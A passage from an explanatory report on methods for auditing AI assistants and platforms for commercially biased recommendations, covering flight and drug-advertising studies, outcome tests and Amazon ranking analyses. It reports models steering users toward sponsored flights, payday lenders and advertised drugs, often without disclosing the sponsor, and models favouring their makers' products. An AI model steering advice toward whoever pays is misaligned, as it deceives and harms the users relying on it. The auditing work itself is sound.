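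The four-point match between the two studies, mentioned at the start of this report, is doubtful because it probably compares values on different scales. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the value is 0.81 in the replication and 0.86 in the original. The 0.81 is a log-odds, the scale that logistic regression uses, and corresponds to a probability of about 69%. The original values look like probabilities because they all lie between 0 and 1, and the value for Claude 4.5 Opus is 0, which as a log-odds would mean that it recommended the sponsored flight half the time. If 0.86 means 86%, the two studies are 17 points apart. For gpt-4o, the replication found a rate of 45%, well below what the original values imply on either reading. A possible explanation given in the replication is that OpenAI had changed the model behind the name in the meantime.

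Estimates also vary with the choice of judge, the language model that classifies the replies. On the same 1,000 replies, the sponsored rate was 47% with gpt-4o as the judge, 65% with gpt-oss-120b and 71% with gpt-4o-mini. Pairing does not solve this problem, because the rate after the request for a table was below 2% with every judge, so the estimated effect of the request still ranges from about 46 to 69 points. In an early version of the replication, a limit on the length of the judge's output made it return nothing, and the resulting sponsored rate was 4.7%, so an auditor who stopped there would have concluded that the models were not biased.

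The most alarming result in the replication also depends on how replies were counted. Both OpenAI models mentioned a payday lender or a payday loan in all 100 replies to a user in financial distress, and the ten open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. The count relied on key phrases, so a reply that warned against payday loans would be counted as promoting them. The researchers checked 30 replies and put this error below 2%, but finding no errors in 30 replies would still be compatible with an error rate of almost 10%. Wu and colleagues found the same tendency. Every model they tested on this question recommended the lenders in at least 60% of replies, except Claude 4.5 Opus, which did so in 1% or fewer.

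### Drug advertisements

Paired tests have also shown distortion in choices among options that are all acceptable. Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a study of drug advertising in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026. According to HealthDay's *AI Health Advice Can Be Influenced By Drug Advertising, Study Warns* (2026), they gave identical clinical cases to twelve models from companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, either alone or directly after a clearly labelled advertisement for a real drug. The study's four experiments covered 33 medical scenarios and produced 258,559 replies.

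HealthDay's *Advertising Influences Large Language Models' Drug Choices* (2026) reports that when models had to choose among four named drugs, they picked the advertised one 35.0% of the time without the advertisement and 47.6% of the time with it. In four combinations of model and scenario, the model went from never choosing the advertised drug to always choosing it. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Drug ads can influence AI treatment recommendations, study finds*, Google's models shifted most on average in an earlier public version of the study, and Anthropic's changed comparatively little.

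In a news release quoted by HealthDay, Omar said he was surprised by how reasonable the answers often appeared. A doctor who checked them one at a time might have approved nearly all of them, because the advertisement changed which of several suitable drugs the model recommended. In a subset of written replies, only 29.9% acknowledged the advertisement. The study found no clear increase in recommendations for advertised drugs that were a worse choice for the patient, or in endorsements of supplements.

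This experiment does not separate the effect of an advertisement's arguments from the effect of its commercial interest. Written replies that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's claims, compared with 19.4% for other replies. The claims may have led the model to choose the drug, or the model may have chosen the drug first and then used the claims to support that choice. A researcher could separate the two effects by presenting the same claims as an unpaid summary. The distinction matters less for an operator that sells advertising. If its model reads a paid advertisement before answering, the whole 12.6 points results from selling the space.

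The flight and drug studies had different results for inferior options. Many models recommended a flight that was plainly worse for the traveller, while the drug advertisements had no clear effect when the advertised drug was worse for the patient. The source of the incentive may explain the difference. Wu and colleagues placed it in the system prompt, which models learn to treat as instructions from the operator, whereas a labelled advertisement is only information. Alternatively, developers may have trained their models more carefully on medicine than on air fares. Neither study varied both the source and the subject, so either explanation could be right. An auditor should therefore include both close calls and clearly inferior options, because a test with only one kind could miss the bias.

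### From a laboratory prompt to a live service

The main objection to all of these studies is that the researchers themselves wrote the incentive into the text that the model read. The results show that a model can be biased this way, but not that any company has done it. A live service might have no such text in its prompt. OpenAI says that the system that selects ChatGPT's advertisements is separate from the one that writes its answers. If this is accurate, ChatGPT's users are not in the situation that the drug study created, in which a model reads an advertisement before it answers.

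The objection goes further for the flight experiment, where the system prompt suggested that the model give partner airlines priority. A model that complied might have been following the suggestion without regard to what the company earned. Good evidence supports this reading. In the replication, raising the commission from 1% to 20% of the fare changed gpt-3.5-turbo's rate of sponsored recommendations by 5 points or less, in no consistent direction, while raising the traveller's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by 78 to 80 points. Wu and colleagues also found that models responded less consistently to the size of the commission than to the cost for the traveller, although some already recommended the sponsor so often that a larger commission could hardly raise the rate. These results suggest that the important question for a live service is whether somebody has asked the model to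 favour an option, which a laboratory test cannot reveal.

A favourable laboratory result would not show that a live service is unbiased either. Wu and colleagues note that they used only prompting. A model that ignored every sponsorship sentence in a prompt could still give distorted advice because of its training or the ranking of its search results.

The objection is correct, and nobody should cite these percentages as estimates of what ChatGPT or any travel site does. They can still help an auditor design a test of a live service. The drug study suggests that an incentive can shift recommendations among acceptable options by about 13 points without making the advice look wrong. The flight experiments suggest that a direct request to favour a sponsor can have a much larger effect, and that an average over all users may hide large differences by wealth. They also suggest recording more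 than the recommended option, such as whether the reply discloses the sponsor and whether it brings up a sponsored alternative that the user did not ask for. GPT-5.1 brought up such an alternative in 88% of trials in which the traveller had already named another airline. Experiments with human participants address whether people notice such steering.

The studies also provide a test that an operator can run on its own system. The objection has much less force there, because the operator can remove the real incentive instead of inventing one. The drug researchers recommend that developers compare their systems' responses with and without advertisements. For the bank assistant, the operator could take a sample of real requests, remove personal details, and run each request through the complete service twice. The first run would use the service as customers use it. For the second, the operator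 would delete the fee from the system prompt and the product data, and stop the ranking program from using it.

Switching these parts off separately as well as together can show where the distortion comes from. Suppose that deleting the fee from the prompt lowers Northgate's share by 1 point, removing it from the ranking lowers the share by 4 points, and doing both lowers it by 4 points. Most of the distortion comes from the ranking, and editing the prompt alone would leave three-quarters of it in place. The separate effects need not add up to the combined effect, because a sentence in the prompt may have no effect once the ranking no longer favours Northgate.

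Two extra runs can show whether the test works. In the first, the operator sends every request twice to the same unaltered service. Some pairs will change because the model picks its words partly at random, but about as many should change in each direction. In the second, the operator adds a blatant instruction to recommend Northgate every time, which the test should detect easily. This kind of check would have exposed the faulty judge that produced the 4.7% figure. The operator should also repeat the whole test whenever the developer updates the model, since the results for gpt-4o suggest that a model can change while its name stays the same.

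An operator that rents its model cannot switch off an incentive that acted during training, because both responses in every pair come from the same trained model. Testing for that incentive would require a second model trained without it, which only the developer could produce.

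## Comparing recommendations with merit and with results

Most outside auditors cannot switch off a fee or a training reward, so they have to work with the recommendations an assistant already makes and whatever they can learn about the options. *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2023) compares two ways to detect bias on online platforms from this kind of information. In a conditioning-on-observables test, an auditor checks whether affiliated options, those that earn the platform extra money, appear more prominently than their quality, price and other legitimate attributes explain. In an outcome test, an auditor checks whether affiliated options turn out as well as other options with the same prominence.

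### Adjusting for merit

For the bank assistant, an auditor could collect the recommendation share of every account on the market and fit this equation:

share_j = a + b × quality_j + c × price_j + ψ × affiliated_j + error_j

Here j is an account, and affiliated_j is 1 if the account pays the operator a fee and 0 otherwise. Regression software finds the values of a, b, c and ψ (psi) that best fit the observed shares. If ψ is 3 percentage points, a fee-paying account has a share 3 points higher than an account of the same quality and price that pays nothing. If the auditor measures prominence by rank, where 1 is the best place, a negative ψ indicates that the assistant favours fee-paying accounts.

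The margin of error around ψ depends mainly on how many accounts the auditor compares. If eight of 20 accounts pay a fee, a million replies would let the auditor measure each share almost perfectly, but the auditor would still have only eight fee-payers to compare with twelve others.

A more serious problem is quality that the auditor has not measured. For a single missing attribute,

estimated ψ = true ψ + (effect of the attribute on share) × (gap in the attribute between affiliated and other options of equal measured merit)

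Suppose that having local branches justifiably adds 6 points to an account's share, and that six of the eight fee-payers have branches but only three of the twelve others do. If the accounts are otherwise comparable, leaving branches out adds 6 × (0.75 − 0.25), or 3 points, to the estimate. Branches could then account for the whole coefficient, even if the assistant did not favour fee-payers. An auditor can calculate how important a missing attribute would have to be to explain a result away, but cannot tell from this whether such an attribute exists.

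Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson applied this kind of test to human advisers in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (2008). They compared houses that American estate agents sold for clients with houses the agents sold for themselves. After adjusting for many housing characteristics, they found that the agents' own houses sold for about 3.7% more and stayed on the market about 9.5 days longer. Commission gives agents little reason to wait for a better offer on a client's house. On a $300,000 house, an extra 3.7% is worth $11,100, but an agent who keeps 1.5% of the price would earn only about $167 of that.

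Agents might also keep their own houses in better condition, which would raise the sale price without any bad advice to clients. But Levitt and Syverson found larger price gaps where agents had a greater information advantage over their clients. Bad advice would produce that pattern, and there is no obvious reason why better upkeep would.

An auditor can also adjust for too much. Suppose the bank assistant has favoured fee-payers for two years, and they have gained customers and reviews as a result. If the auditor uses the number of reviews as a measure of quality, those extra reviews will count as merit in the regression, and ψ will shrink, perhaps to zero, hiding the favouring. The safest controls are attributes that the assistant's recommendations could not have changed, such as an account's interest rate, or values recorded before the fee began. But reviews do contain real information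 about quality, so a careful auditor would report ψ both with and without them.

### Checking results

The outcome test is older than online platforms. *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* (Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, 2022) traces it to the economist Gary Becker, who gave mortgage lending as an example. If a bank's loans to black customers are more profitable than its loans to white customers, the bank may be holding black applicants to a higher standard, since a bank that cared only about profit would lend to more of them.

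For a recommended product the reasoning runs the other way. If customers who took Northgate's account on the assistant's advice did worse than customers who took equally prominent accounts, the assistant probably placed Northgate too high. In a simple form, the auditor fits

outcome_j = typical outcome at that prominence + g × affiliated_j + error_j

and a negative g indicates favouring. The auditor does not need to know about branches, because an honest assistant would already have taken them into account when deciding how prominent to make each account.

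This advantage holds only if prominence affects affiliated and other options equally, and nothing else related to affiliation, such as an advertising campaign, changes the outcome. The outcome must also be something an honest adviser would try to achieve, which often rules out sales.

Reimers and Waldfogel connect both tests to a definition of biased ranking. In their model, a platform gives each product a score and sorts products from the highest score to the lowest:

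score_j = κ₁ × ln(price_j) + κ₂ × appeal_j + ψ × affiliated_j

Appeal is how much consumers would want the product regardless of its position on the page. If κ₁ is zero, the ranking serves only consumers. If κ₁ equals κ₂, it approximately maximises sellers' revenue, and values in between trade off the interests of consumers and sellers. The ranking is biased if ψ is not zero, because consumers and sellers then get less combined benefit than they could have had. A platform that earns a higher commission on its own products has a reason to bias its ranking this way.

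This definition suits a marketplace better than an adviser. It allows a ranking to favour expensive products because sellers earn more from them, as long as it does so for every seller. Someone who asks an assistant which account to open has no reason to accept a higher price for the sellers' benefit, so an auditor of advice should treat a high price only as a cost to the user.

### Two tests, different answers

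To measure how often each test is right, Reimers and Waldfogel simulated platforms whose bias they had set. Each of 200 markets had 50 products. The platform had data on two attributes that predicted sales, and the auditor had data on only one. Across all the settings they tried, the conditioning-on-observables test gave the correct answer 78% of the time, and the outcome test did so 98% of the time.

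Despite the 78% figure, the conditioning-on-observables test correctly found no bias in only 13% of the cases where there was none. The platform's products had the same average rank, 14, in a setting with strong bias and in one with no bias but a strong hidden advantage. When the auditor could also see the missing attribute, the linear version of the test was right in every case with bias and in 93% of cases without it.

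The simulation's design favors the outcome test by guaranteeing the conditions that the test needs. Apart from its bias, the simulated platform ranked products purely by expected sales, and rank affected every product's sales in the same proportion. These conditions may not hold on real platforms. Reimers and Waldfogel also ran both tests on three sets of real rankings.

| Rankings | Group tested | Conditioning-on-observables test | Outcome test |
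|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's daily e-book deals, 2022 | Amazon's own titles | 5.2 places too high | 42.9 places too high |
| Expedia hotel searches, 2013 | Hotel chains | 0.57 places too low | 1.77 places too low |
| Spotify's lists of new songs, 2017 | Major record labels | 1.2 places too high | 4.2 places too low |

The Expedia figures show how to convert a difference in outcomes into a number of places in a ranking. After adjustment for the effect of position, users were about 0.72 percentage points more likely to choose a chain hotel than an independent hotel at the same rank. Each step down the list was associated with a fall of about 0.41 points in the likelihood of being chosen. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the chain hotel an advantage equivalent to 1.77 places. Expedia owned no hotels, so this example illustrates the method but doesn't test for self-interest.

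Both tests indicate that Amazon favours its own e-books. These had an average position of 17.5 on a list of about 50, compared with 26.5 for other publishers' books, but sold less than half as many copies on average. The size of the bias is much less certain. The estimate of 42.9 places is impossible, because books with an average position of 17.5 cannot fall that far on a list of about 50. Reimers and Waldfogel's fuller model, which estimates consumers' preferences and the platform's ranking rule separately, gives a more plausible 23.6 places. It also estimates the loss from the bias at 3.3% of the benefit to consumers and 5.3% of revenue. Even the direction of the bias is inferred from imperfect data. The sales figures are estimated from Amazon's sales ranks and may not separate purchases from borrowing through Kindle Unlimited, a subscription that includes nearly all of Amazon's own titles.

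Spotify is the most instructive case because the two tests give opposite results about which labels benefited. The major labels owned substantial stakes in Spotify, so observers suspected it of favouring them. Their songs ranked higher than predicted from the artists' earlier popularity and musical features such as tempo and "danceability". But at any given rank, they attracted over 40% more streams than independent songs. A simple explanation is that major-label songs had an appeal that the measured features did not capture and that Spotify's curators only partly recognised.

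The outcome test may be wrong here too. If major labels spent more on promotion outside Spotify, their songs would attract more streams at any rank. A curator who wanted to help listeners discover unfamiliar music might reasonably ignore that advantage. Stream counts were also missing for the 64% of listings that never reached a country's daily top 200, and Reimers and Waldfogel filled these gaps with the lowest count they could observe.

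### Does Amazon's search favour Amazon?

The largest dispute over the conditioning-on-observables test concerns Amazon's search results. In *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms*, Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2024) studied Amazon's German, French and British sites between May 2020 and January 2021, before the European Union adopted its ban on self-preferencing by dominant platforms. They measured each product's visibility as its share of attention across a million daily searches, weighting popular searches and positions near the top of the page more heavily.

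They chose their controls carefully, starting with attributes that anyone can observe, such as price and ratings, and checking them against the list of ranking factors that EU rules oblige Amazon to publish. They also asked 300 British shoppers what influenced their choices. Price mattered to 86% and product reviews to 80%, but only 9% cared who the seller was, apart from the seller's reviews. This supports the view that ownership should not affect the ranking.

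One part of the study followed products that both Amazon and outside sellers supplied. Amazon's site features one seller of each product as the default, and the default changes over time. Jürgensmeier and Skiera could therefore compare the same product's visibility under Amazon and under an outside seller, which removes every fixed difference in quality. Before adjustment, best-selling products were 11% to 39% more visible when Amazon was the default seller, depending on the country. After adjustment, a clear advantage remained in only one of eight samples, French best-sellers, where it was 4.9%.

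That one result is weak evidence of favouring. If Amazon favoured itself nowhere, eight independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would still produce at least one false alarm about a third of the time. The other seven results do not prove neutrality. For batteries, the estimated advantage was 24%, but with only 50 products the uncertainty ranged from about −11% to +73%. Pooling the best-sellers from all three countries gave an estimated advantage of 1.6%, with a range from about −4% to +8%.

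The other part of the study compared 749 products from Amazon's house brand, Amazon Basics, with up to five close substitutes each. Amazon Basics products were less visible than their attributes warranted, by 46.0% in France, 48.2% in Britain and 49.5% in Germany.

Most of this penalty comes from the adjustment. Without it, Amazon Basics products were only 9.6% less visible than their rivals. But they sold better and had about 4.5 times as many reviews, so the regression predicted that they would be far more visible than they were. A platform can influence past sales and reviews, which the regression used as controls. Amazon Basics products had 2.9 times as much sponsored visibility as their rivals, and such placements bring sales. If Amazon's promotion produced some of those sales, the regression counted the effect of that promotion as merit and exaggerated the penalty.

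Jürgensmeier and Skiera's own outcome test gives some support to this reading. It compared the sales of equally visible products, after adjusting for price and sponsored placements, and found a disadvantage for Amazon Basics in France but no clear difference in Germany or Britain. Neither test found that Amazon favoured Amazon Basics anywhere.

A real penalty against Amazon's own brand is plausible. Jürgensmeier and Skiera suggest that Amazon might hold back a brand widely recognised as its own to avoid criticism, and make up for it with sponsored placements. They also note that Amazon earns commission on outside sellers' products without the risk of making them. *Dynamic Recommendation Bias* (Drugov and Jeon, 2026) shows in theory that a subscription service's bias can go in either direction. Recommending its own content strengthens the service's position in later negotiations with suppliers,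 while favouring whatever content seems best in advance makes the subscription more attractive to users.

Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and Alexander MacKay reached a different conclusion in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (2023). According to Jürgensmeier and Skiera, the three researchers used individual consumers' search results and found that, for some search terms, Amazon ranked its own brands higher than competing products with similar prices, ratings and delivery options.

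Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each study averaged over. If Amazon gave its brands a 20% advantage on searches that account for 5% of their visibility and none elsewhere, the advantage across the whole site would be 1%, too small for Jürgensmeier and Skiera to detect. The choice of controls matters at least as much. Jürgensmeier and Skiera adjusted for past sales and say that Farronato and colleagues did not. Ranking data alone cannot show whether Amazon's brands sell well because shoppers like them or because Amazon promoted them. Leaving out sales makes a fair ranking look biased in the first case, and including them makes a biased ranking look fair in the second.

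The evidence therefore does not settle whether Amazon's search generally favours Amazon. The platform studies also cannot be sorted simply into those that found favouring and those that did not. Luis Aguiar, Joel Waldfogel and Sarah Waldfogel, who supplied the Spotify data in the table above, had developed an outcome test for favouring in *Playlisting Favorites* (2021). On those data, the test indicates that Spotify favoured independent labels, which owned much less of Spotify than the major labels did.

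### Why averages mislead

Comparing average results can be badly misleading, even with perfect data. Suppose the bank assistant recommends an account only if it predicts that at least 60% of similar customers will be satisfied, and uses the same minimum for affiliated and independent accounts. Some recommendations satisfy 90% of customers, and others satisfy only the minimum 60%.

| | Excellent matches | Marginal matches | Average satisfaction |
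|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliated accounts | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84% |
| Independent accounts | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66% |

The assistant treats both groups identically, but their averages differ by 18 points. An auditor who compared the averages would wrongly conclude that the assistant was holding affiliated accounts to a stricter standard.

The same arithmetic can hide favouritism. If the operator lowers the standard for affiliated accounts and their marginal matches now satisfy only 50% of customers, their average falls just 2 points, to 82%. That is still far above the independent accounts' 66%, so the auditor would again infer a bias against affiliated accounts when the operator is actually favouring them.

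An operator can estimate the assistant's bar for recommendations from the marginal matches, which drop out when the assistant is made slightly stricter. Suppose the normal version makes 1,000 affiliated recommendations, which satisfy 840 customers. A stricter version, used for an equally large random group of customers, makes 900 and satisfies 780. That is 100 fewer recommendations and 60 fewer satisfied customers, so the marginal satisfaction rate is 60%. If independent accounts fall from 1,000 recommendations and 660 satisfied customers to 900 and 600, their marginal rate is also 60%, which correctly indicates no bias.

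Subtracting one large total from another gives an imprecise estimate. With these numbers, the 60% for affiliated accounts has a margin of error of at least 30 points. The operator can instead run both versions on every request, send customers the normal reply, and record which recommendations the stricter version would have dropped. Following the 100 customers who received those recommendations reduces the margin of error to about 10 points.

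An auditor who sees only ranked lists can test for bias by comparing the outcomes of adjacent candidates. Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu (2021), in *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists*, show that in an unbiased ranking the higher of two adjacent candidates should do at least as well on average, whichever group each belongs to. They tested this on a LinkedIn system that scores people to decide whom to notify about a job. When a woman ranked directly above a man, the man systematically had the better outcome. Using the scores themselves, which an outside auditor would rarely see, they confirmed that the system underestimated men relative to women.

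The problem of averages is smaller here because neighbours tend to be similar. If options are spread evenly at random over a quality scale from 0 to 100, neighbours differ by about 20 points when there are four options and by about 2 when there are fifty. The method therefore works best for products with many close rivals. It can still miss a small bias, since the higher option may still be better than its neighbour after a slight undeserved promotion.

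Canay and colleagues prove that even perfect knowledge of marginal results can mislead if the decision-maker's threshold varies with something the auditor cannot see. In their main example, a judge deciding which defendants to release before trial might accept a higher risk from those who have jobs or children, whatever their race. Comparing the marginal defendants of each race could then suggest bias in a fair judge, miss it in a biased one, or get the direction of the bias wrong.

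The bank assistant could have the same problem. Suppose it requires a 50% chance of satisfaction for customers who need an account today and 70% for everyone else, because urgent customers lose more by waiting. It applies these thresholds to every bank. Northgate satisfies 50% of urgent customers and 90% of the others, so its marginal cases are urgent customers. An independent rival satisfies 80% of urgent customers and 70% of the others, so its marginal cases are non-urgent customers. An auditor who cannot see urgency will find a marginal satisfaction rate of 50% for Northgate and 70% for the rival, and will wrongly conclude that the assistant favours Northgate. This error arises even if both banks have the same mix of customers.

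If the auditor can see urgency, they can solve this by comparing urgent customers only with each other. Otherwise the test is valid only if the assistant applies the same bar to all customers within each group of accounts. That is a strong assumption, because the assistant is supposed to adapt its advice to each user. Canay and colleagues also note that a different bar can reflect inaccurate predictions as well as preference. For example, an assistant that overrates Northgate because the web is full of praise for it would fail the outcome test even if no fee influenced it.

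### Applying the tests to assistants

Researchers have begun to apply the conditioning-on-observables approach to AI assistants. In *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank their own companies' AI products against competitors' for coding, mathematics, scientific reasoning, general knowledge and operational tasks. They measured merit with performance benchmarks. Overall, they found the unexplained advantage of 0.2 positions mentioned earlier. Models from all three companies favoured their own company's products, OpenAI's most strongly.

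An auditor would see an average shift of 0.2 positions if a model moved its maker's product up one place in every fifth ranking. The omitted-quality objection applies to this result because benchmarks leave out much that a buyer might value, such as price, speed and ease of use. But an unmeasured strength of one company's product cannot by itself explain why each company's models favour its own products.

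An auditor could compare how different companies' models rank the same product. If OpenAI's models give an OpenAI product an average rank of 1.8 and other companies' models give it 2.0, the gap of 0.2 cannot come from any strength that all the models recognise. The gap would probably overstate how much OpenAI's models favour the product, though, because rival models that move their own companies' products up also push OpenAI's down. A model from a company with no product in the ranking would be a better comparison.

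Even clear evidence of bias would not show that money caused it. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* found that a model's preference for options associated with it came from how it identified itself, which could happen without anyone having rewarded sales. The paper also notes that a model in a consumer app may have features and knowledge of its origins that the API version lacks, so results from one may not apply to the other.

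The choice of requests can also produce a misleading coefficient. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* found that six models often left out large, established brands when a request named only a product category. Describing a consumer's goals and constraints could lead the models to include those brands, so a low share need not mean that a model lacks information about a brand. For cordless drills and hiking jackets, the models also tended to recommend premium brands. If an operator's partners were premium brands, an auditor who used only requests like "a good drill" could mistake this general tendency for favouring the partners. Requests with realistic budgets and needs would make the comparison fairer.

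To run an outcome test on an assistant, an auditor would need a record of what it recommended and how prominently, which options were affiliated, and what happened to users afterwards. For bank accounts, useful outcomes would include the charges each customer paid over the following year and whether the customer switched away. These measures avoid the weaknesses of satisfaction scores and sales figures described earlier.

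The auditor would also need some recommendations made at random. Otherwise, customers who receive different recommendations also differ from the start, and a good result may reflect the customer more than the account. Expedia, for example, had shuffled the order of hotels in 121,545 of the 399,342 searches, so Reimers and Waldfogel could separate the effect of a hotel's position from the appeal that had put it there.

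Recommending accounts at random to everyone would give some customers plainly unsuitable ones, so the operator could limit the experiment to customers for whom the assistant rates Northgate and an independent rival almost equally, and choose between the two at random. Suppose it does this for 2,000 customers, split evenly, and after a year 70% of those sent to Northgate have avoided overdraft charges, compared with 76% of those sent to the rival. The difference is 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4. On this measure, the assistant has been rating Northgate too highly relative to the rival for these customers.

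The comparison should include customers who ignored the advice, because they may differ from those who followed it and dropping them would undo the randomisation. It should also measure everything the assistant was right to consider. If Northgate's customers pay more overdraft charges but earn more interest on their savings, the auditor should compare the total gain or loss, or the assistant will appear biased for making a reasonable trade-off.

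## What changes when incentives change

An auditor who compares recommendations with merit can never be sure they have measured everything that makes Northgate a good bank. But a bank's real advantages usually change slowly, while an incentive can start on a particular day. If Northgate starts paying a fee on 1 March and its share of recommendations jumps that week, the branches it has had for decades cannot explain the jump.

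A dated change of this kind is a natural experiment because it exposes some replies to an incentive and leaves others alone, without the auditor having to arrange it. The change might be a new training reward, the launch of advertising or a takeover. A takeover is useful because the product is the same the day after the sale as the day before, so the auditor can compare how an assistant treats it under two owners. Even then, news of the deal may put the brand's name on hundreds of web pages that the assistant can search, which could also affect its replies.

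### One series, before and after

An interrupted time series needs only one group. The auditor sends the same requests every week, starting well before the change, and fits

share_t = a + b × t + c × after_t + d × weeks_since_t + error_t

Here t is the week number, after_t is 0 before the change and 1 from then on, and weeks_since_t is the number of weeks since the change. The coefficient b is the trend before the change, c is the immediate jump, and d is any change in the trend afterwards.

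Suppose an assistant's free tier starts to carry advertising. A partner brand (one that advertises there) averages a share of 18% over the twelve weeks before the launch and 24% over the twelve weeks after. If the share was flat beforehand, the jump is 6 percentage points. If it was already rising by a quarter of a point a week, the trend alone would have added 3 points between the two periods, leaving a jump of 3 points.

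The method assumes that the earlier trend would have continued and that nothing else affecting the recommendations changed on the same date. The second assumption is hard to defend for an AI assistant because developers update their models so often.

Seer Interactive's blog post *ChatGPT changed their algorithm 46 days before announcing ads* shows the difficulty of detecting incentive-driven bias from aggregate patterns. The marketing agency went back through 206,412 ChatGPT responses that it had tracked for 43 brands and dated a shift to 1 December 2025. It concluded that OpenAI had changed the algorithm before announcing advertising.

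Around the same time, however, OpenAI changed the model most users got. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI brings cheaper subscription tier "Go" to more markets*, OpenAI stopped choosing a model automatically for each request on the Free and Go tiers and made the faster GPT-5.2 Instant the default to save money. A different model could easily name different brands and cite different websites for reasons unrelated to advertising. Seer also began its investigation because the January data looked strange, and searching three months of data for a break is more likely to turn one up by chance than testing a date fixed in advance.

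### Adding a comparison group

Difference-in-differences deals with some of these coincidences by subtracting the change in a group that the incentive did not reach:

estimate = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)

Suppose the assistant also has a paid tier without advertising, where the partner brand's share rose from 17% to 20%. Subtracting this rise from the rise in the tier with advertising gives an estimate of (24 − 18) − (20 − 17), or 3 percentage points. A better product from the brand or a model update in both tiers could explain the 3 points of growth common to both tiers.

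The assumption is that, without advertising, the brand's share would have changed by the same amount in both tiers. Economists call this parallel trends. The tiers can start at different levels, and can even use different models, as long as the gap between them would have stayed constant. An auditor can check whether the tiers moved together in earlier months. If they did, the assumption is more believable but not proven, since something other than advertising could still have changed the gap at the launch.

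Whether two trends are parallel also depends on whether change is measured in percentage points or in percent. If the ad-free share had gone from 6% to 8%, the formula would give an estimate of 4 points, even though the brand's share had grown by a third in both tiers. An auditor who expected equal percentage growth would find no effect. The choice matters little when the groups start at similar levels, as they do here at 18% and 17%.

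Subtraction also adds noise, because all four shares are uncertain. If each share comes from 4,000 independent replies, the estimate is 3 points plus or minus 2.5. With 1,000 replies each, the margin is 4.9 points, and the auditor cannot rule out chance.

A triple difference removes a further source of error by subtracting the same contrast for brands that do not advertise.

| | Before | After | Change |
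|---|---|---|---|
| Partner brand, tier with advertising | 18% | 24% | +6 |
| Partner brand, ad-free tier | 17% | 20% | +3 |
| Non-advertisers' average, tier with advertising | 12% | 14% | +2 |
| Non-advertisers' average, ad-free tier | 12% | 13% | +1 |

triple difference = (6 − 3) − (2 − 1) = 2 percentage points

The non-advertisers also gained an extra point in the tier with advertising, perhaps because an update made replies there longer, so they named more brands of every kind. The auditor no longer has to assume that the tiers would otherwise have moved in parallel, only that whatever else drove them apart affected the partner brand and the non-advertisers equally.

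The comparison brands should not be the partner's direct rivals. If each reply recommends one brand, any recommendations the partner gains are lost by other brands. If advertising adds 3 points to the partner's share and three non-advertising rivals lose a point each, the rivals' contrast is −1 and the triple difference is 3 − (−1), or 4 points, which exaggerates the distortion. Brands from another product category avoid this problem but require more replies. With a single non-advertising brand and 4,000 replies per share, the margin of error is 3.2 points, so the estimate of 2 could be due to chance. The auditor would need over 10,000 replies for each of the eight shares. Averaging over many non-advertisers reduces the margin, but each of the partner brand's four shares would still need more than 6,000 replies.

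More replies would not help if advertising affected both tiers. A developer might retrain the model behind both tiers in a way that pleases advertisers. The partner brand would then rise in the ad-free tier too, and the subtraction would remove that part of the distortion from the estimate. In the table, the partner gained 3 points in the ad-free tier and the non-advertisers gained 1. The 2-point gap could reflect a better product or distortion that has reached paying customers.

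### Amazon and the Digital Markets Act

Amazon's search rankings are a real example of pressure against a company favouring its own products. On 6 September 2023, the European Commission designated Amazon a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act, which forbids gatekeepers to rank their own products more favourably than similar ones from other companies, and gave it six months to comply. Later that September, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon, claiming, among other things, that it favoured its own products in search over ones it knew to be better.

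Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, ran 100 common searches every week on 22 of Amazon's national sites, from late June 2023 to March 2024. The searches yielded more than 8 million usable listings, to which he fitted

rank = characteristics + α × own_brand + ψ × own_brand × after + search + error

The characteristics include price, star rating, number of ratings and whether the listing was sponsored. The search term gives each weekly search on each site its own baseline, so the regression compares Amazon's products only with others in the same results. A negative α means Amazon's brands ranked better than their characteristics predict. ψ is the difference-in-differences estimate.

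Before the designation, Amazon's own brands ranked 31.9 places better than predicted. Afterwards the advantage was 10.6 places smaller, with a margin of error of about 1.3.

Shoppers may like Amazon's brands for reasons that the regression leaves out, so the 31.9 places do not prove favouring. The change is much harder to explain by such preferences. Waldfogel's weekly estimates show the advantage falling abruptly from about 30 places to 20 in the autumn, and hundreds of products are unlikely to lose that much appeal within weeks. Their prices relative to other products did not detectably change. Eight other common brands, including Logitech and Samsung, kept roughly the same positions, so a general change to the ranking program is an unlikely explanation.

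In a triple difference comparing the EU with other countries, Amazon's advantage fell by only 0.7 places more in the EU, with a margin of error of about 2.6. The European law may have had a larger effect than this, because the other countries are a poor comparison group. The FTC's lawsuit had increased the pressure in the United States at the same time, and Amazon may have preferred to change its ranking everywhere at once. The study is strong evidence that Amazon changed how it treated its own brands, but weak evidence about which authority was responsible.

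An auditor who followed individual products would have missed most of this, because a given product moved only about 2 places in a given search. In a revised version of the study, *Amazon self-preferencing in the face of heightened antitrust scrutiny* (Waldfogel, 2024), roughly three-quarters of the effect comes from which products appeared in the results at all. Amazon was reportedly closing dozens of house brands at the time, so the revision counts only products still on sale. The share of Amazon's products that reached the first three pages of results fell from nearly 55% to roughly 45% in October. An auditor of an AI assistant should record which options disappear from the replies, as well as the order of those that remain.

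None of this shows whether the earlier ranking was unfair. Amazon declared in March 2024 that its ranking was neutral. Waldfogel points out that if this was true, the more favourable ranking of the previous summer was not neutral. He also accepts that the old positions may have suited shoppers, in which case the change made shoppers worse off.

### Testing ChatGPT's advertising

OpenAI has introduced advertising in ChatGPT country by country, and only on the Free and Go tiers. An auditor could therefore use both countries and tiers as comparison groups. No published audit appears to have done so, though Seer's before-and-after analysis comes closest. The table gives the main dates in 2026, taken from OpenAI's announcements and, for April, its *ChatGPT release notes*.

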